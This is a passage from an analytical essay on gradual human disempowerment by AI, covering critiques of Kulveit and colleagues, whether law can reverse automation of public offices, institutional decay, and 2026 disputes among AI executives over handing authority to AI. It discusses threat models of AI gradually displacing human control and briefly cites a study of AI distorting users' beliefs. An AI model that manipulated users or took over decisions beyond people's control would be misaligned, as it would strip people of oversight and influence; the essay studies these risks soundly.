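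Jedlička's historical examples are less reassuring than his argument. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Neither movement stopped the machines, and he concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. American screenwriters did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won rules on the use of AI. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage. People who resist while they are still needed therefore have much more bargaining power than people who wait.

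He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. For example, the EU's stronger protections for workers might absorb much of the shock. Critch's essay already addresses this point in its third version, where countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance as business moves elsewhere. Tax competition between countries suggests that such pressure is real but limited, since many high-tax countries remain rich.

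Jedlička thinks conflict is likely between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost out to it, and he criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI-equipped security forces would prevent a revolt. His reply makes it less plausible that people will quietly become irrelevant and more plausible that there will be a violent struggle.

The cultural part of the loop has the least evidence. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though that could still mean many people because so many use AI. The study also measured effects on individuals, which can occur in a society that people firmly control and be absent in one where people have no influence over their government.

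### Why law might not reverse it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to correct these changes through law, because the legal system would also come to depend less on them. AI systems would help to draft, interpret and enforce laws, and ordinary people might need AI to understand the rules they live under.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the federal subpoenas suggest that officials can still hold the most advanced AI developers accountable. But those officials were responding to a break-in, and gradual disempowerment may involve no such incident. California's reporting law and the EU's code would not require a company to report that its AI systems had gradually taken over most of the decisions in a town hall.

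Whether the process can be reversed depends partly on staffing. Suppose a benefits office employs 200 caseworkers, who each decide 500 claims a year. It hands the work to AI agents and keeps five people to deal with complaints. Ten years later, the legislature requires a human decision on every claim, but five caseworkers can decide only 2.5% of them. Even though the law is valid and everyone wants to obey it, the office would first have to recruit and train 195 people, perhaps with nobody left who remembers how the work was done.

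Reversing the change would be expensive, but a determined government could manage it within a few years. The town would therefore not meet the standard for permanent disempowerment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Reversal would be harder if every office in the country had done the same and the colleges had stopped training caseworkers. Nobody has identified a point at which reversal becomes impossible, and there may not be one. The cost might keep rising until no government is willing to pay it.

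AI could also make citizens stronger. Someone facing eviction who cannot afford a lawyer might use an AI system to find the relevant law and write a competent defence. Kapoor and colleagues count bans on AI legal advice among the ways people harm the public by protecting existing arrangements. Access to such advice is probably the best reason for optimism about law, because many people have rights they can't afford to use.

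However, giving citizens better tools could add to the pressure to automate the courts, unless the legislature pays for more judges. If tenants contest ten times as many evictions, the court needs either many more judges or some way to decide cases without them, which is cheaper.

Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing income from AI to support people and their participation, and measuring how much influence people have in each part of society. These proposals assume that law still has some power. Measurement may be the most useful for now. A government could publish, for each agency, the share of decisions that a person made, how often a person overturned an AI system's decision, and how long the agency could operate with the system switched off.

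### Institutions that fail while AI works as intended

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) reaches an equally bleak conclusion through a different argument. Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, are concerned with civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. They argue that these institutions work because people in them cooperate, explain themselves and can challenge one another, and that AI systems weaken this by eroding expertise, cutting short decision-making and isolating people from each other. According to Hendrix's summary of their position in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (2026), AI does most of this while working exactly as intended.

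Their argument therefore doesn't depend on a loss of control. A court could decline because its judges had lost the habit of reasoning through a case, even if it could correct its AI system or switch it off at any moment. Hartzog and Silbey expect such a court to become worse at its job, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about a court that becomes quicker and more consistent while the public loses any say in what it does. An efficiency review would catch the decline in performance sooner than the public's loss of influence.

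Hartzog and Silbey's diagnosis has the advantage of applying to AI that people already use, but it allows too little for differences in design and use. A tool that finds relevant precedents might strengthen a judge's reasoning, while one that writes the judgment might replace it. Hartzog and Silbey also have to separate the effects of AI from an older decline. Public trust in institutions has been falling for years, according to a discussion of their essay in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review one another's work.

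If they are even partly right, the final premise of *Gradual Disempowerment* becomes more plausible. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform themselves while there is time. Hartzog and Silbey likewise regard the ability to adapt as an institution's greatest strength. If relying on AI damages that ability first, the delay may help less than Kapoor and colleagues hope.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

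In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should deliberately give up some of their authority. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

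Rival executives presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

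People who support handing more decisions to AI systems most often cite self-driving cars. They argue that once cars drive more safely than people do, it is irrational to insist on driving. The argument works well for driving, partly because a city that allows the cars can later ban them. Letting an AI system decide whether the city may ban them would be a different kind of handover. Amodei's defenders can fairly say that he has mostly talked about the first kind, though his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* also imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people.

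The executives are mostly arguing about a deliberate transfer of power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe one that nobody has to choose. A government could reject every proposal to let AI rule and still approve, one at a time, many reasonable requests to let AI handle permits, tax audits or parole reports. Wang and Amodei could both get what they say they want, and gradual disempowerment could still follow. Their statements are also weak evidence of what their companies will do, because both companies sell these systems and some AI leaders privately fear that talk of a handover will feed a political backlash.

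Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, came closest to Kulveit and colleagues' concern in a Harvard lecture that he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He said the AI industry has largely accepted that machines will replace people as the driving force of society, and he urged his audience to reject that consensus. He called it a consensus because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they think it is good, according to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

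The belief that people will be sidelined can help make itself true. Jedlička compares such beliefs to a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. A hospital manager who is sure that people will be sidelined anyway has little reason to pay for human oversight this year. The same belief can also lead people to fight back, which is why Jedlička expects that anticipating very advanced AI will cause upheaval even if it arrives late or never.

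At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei has also said that AI's ability to improve its own successors may need limits. If only one company observed such a limit, it would mostly lose customers to the others, so either proposal would need a shared rule and somebody able to enforce it.
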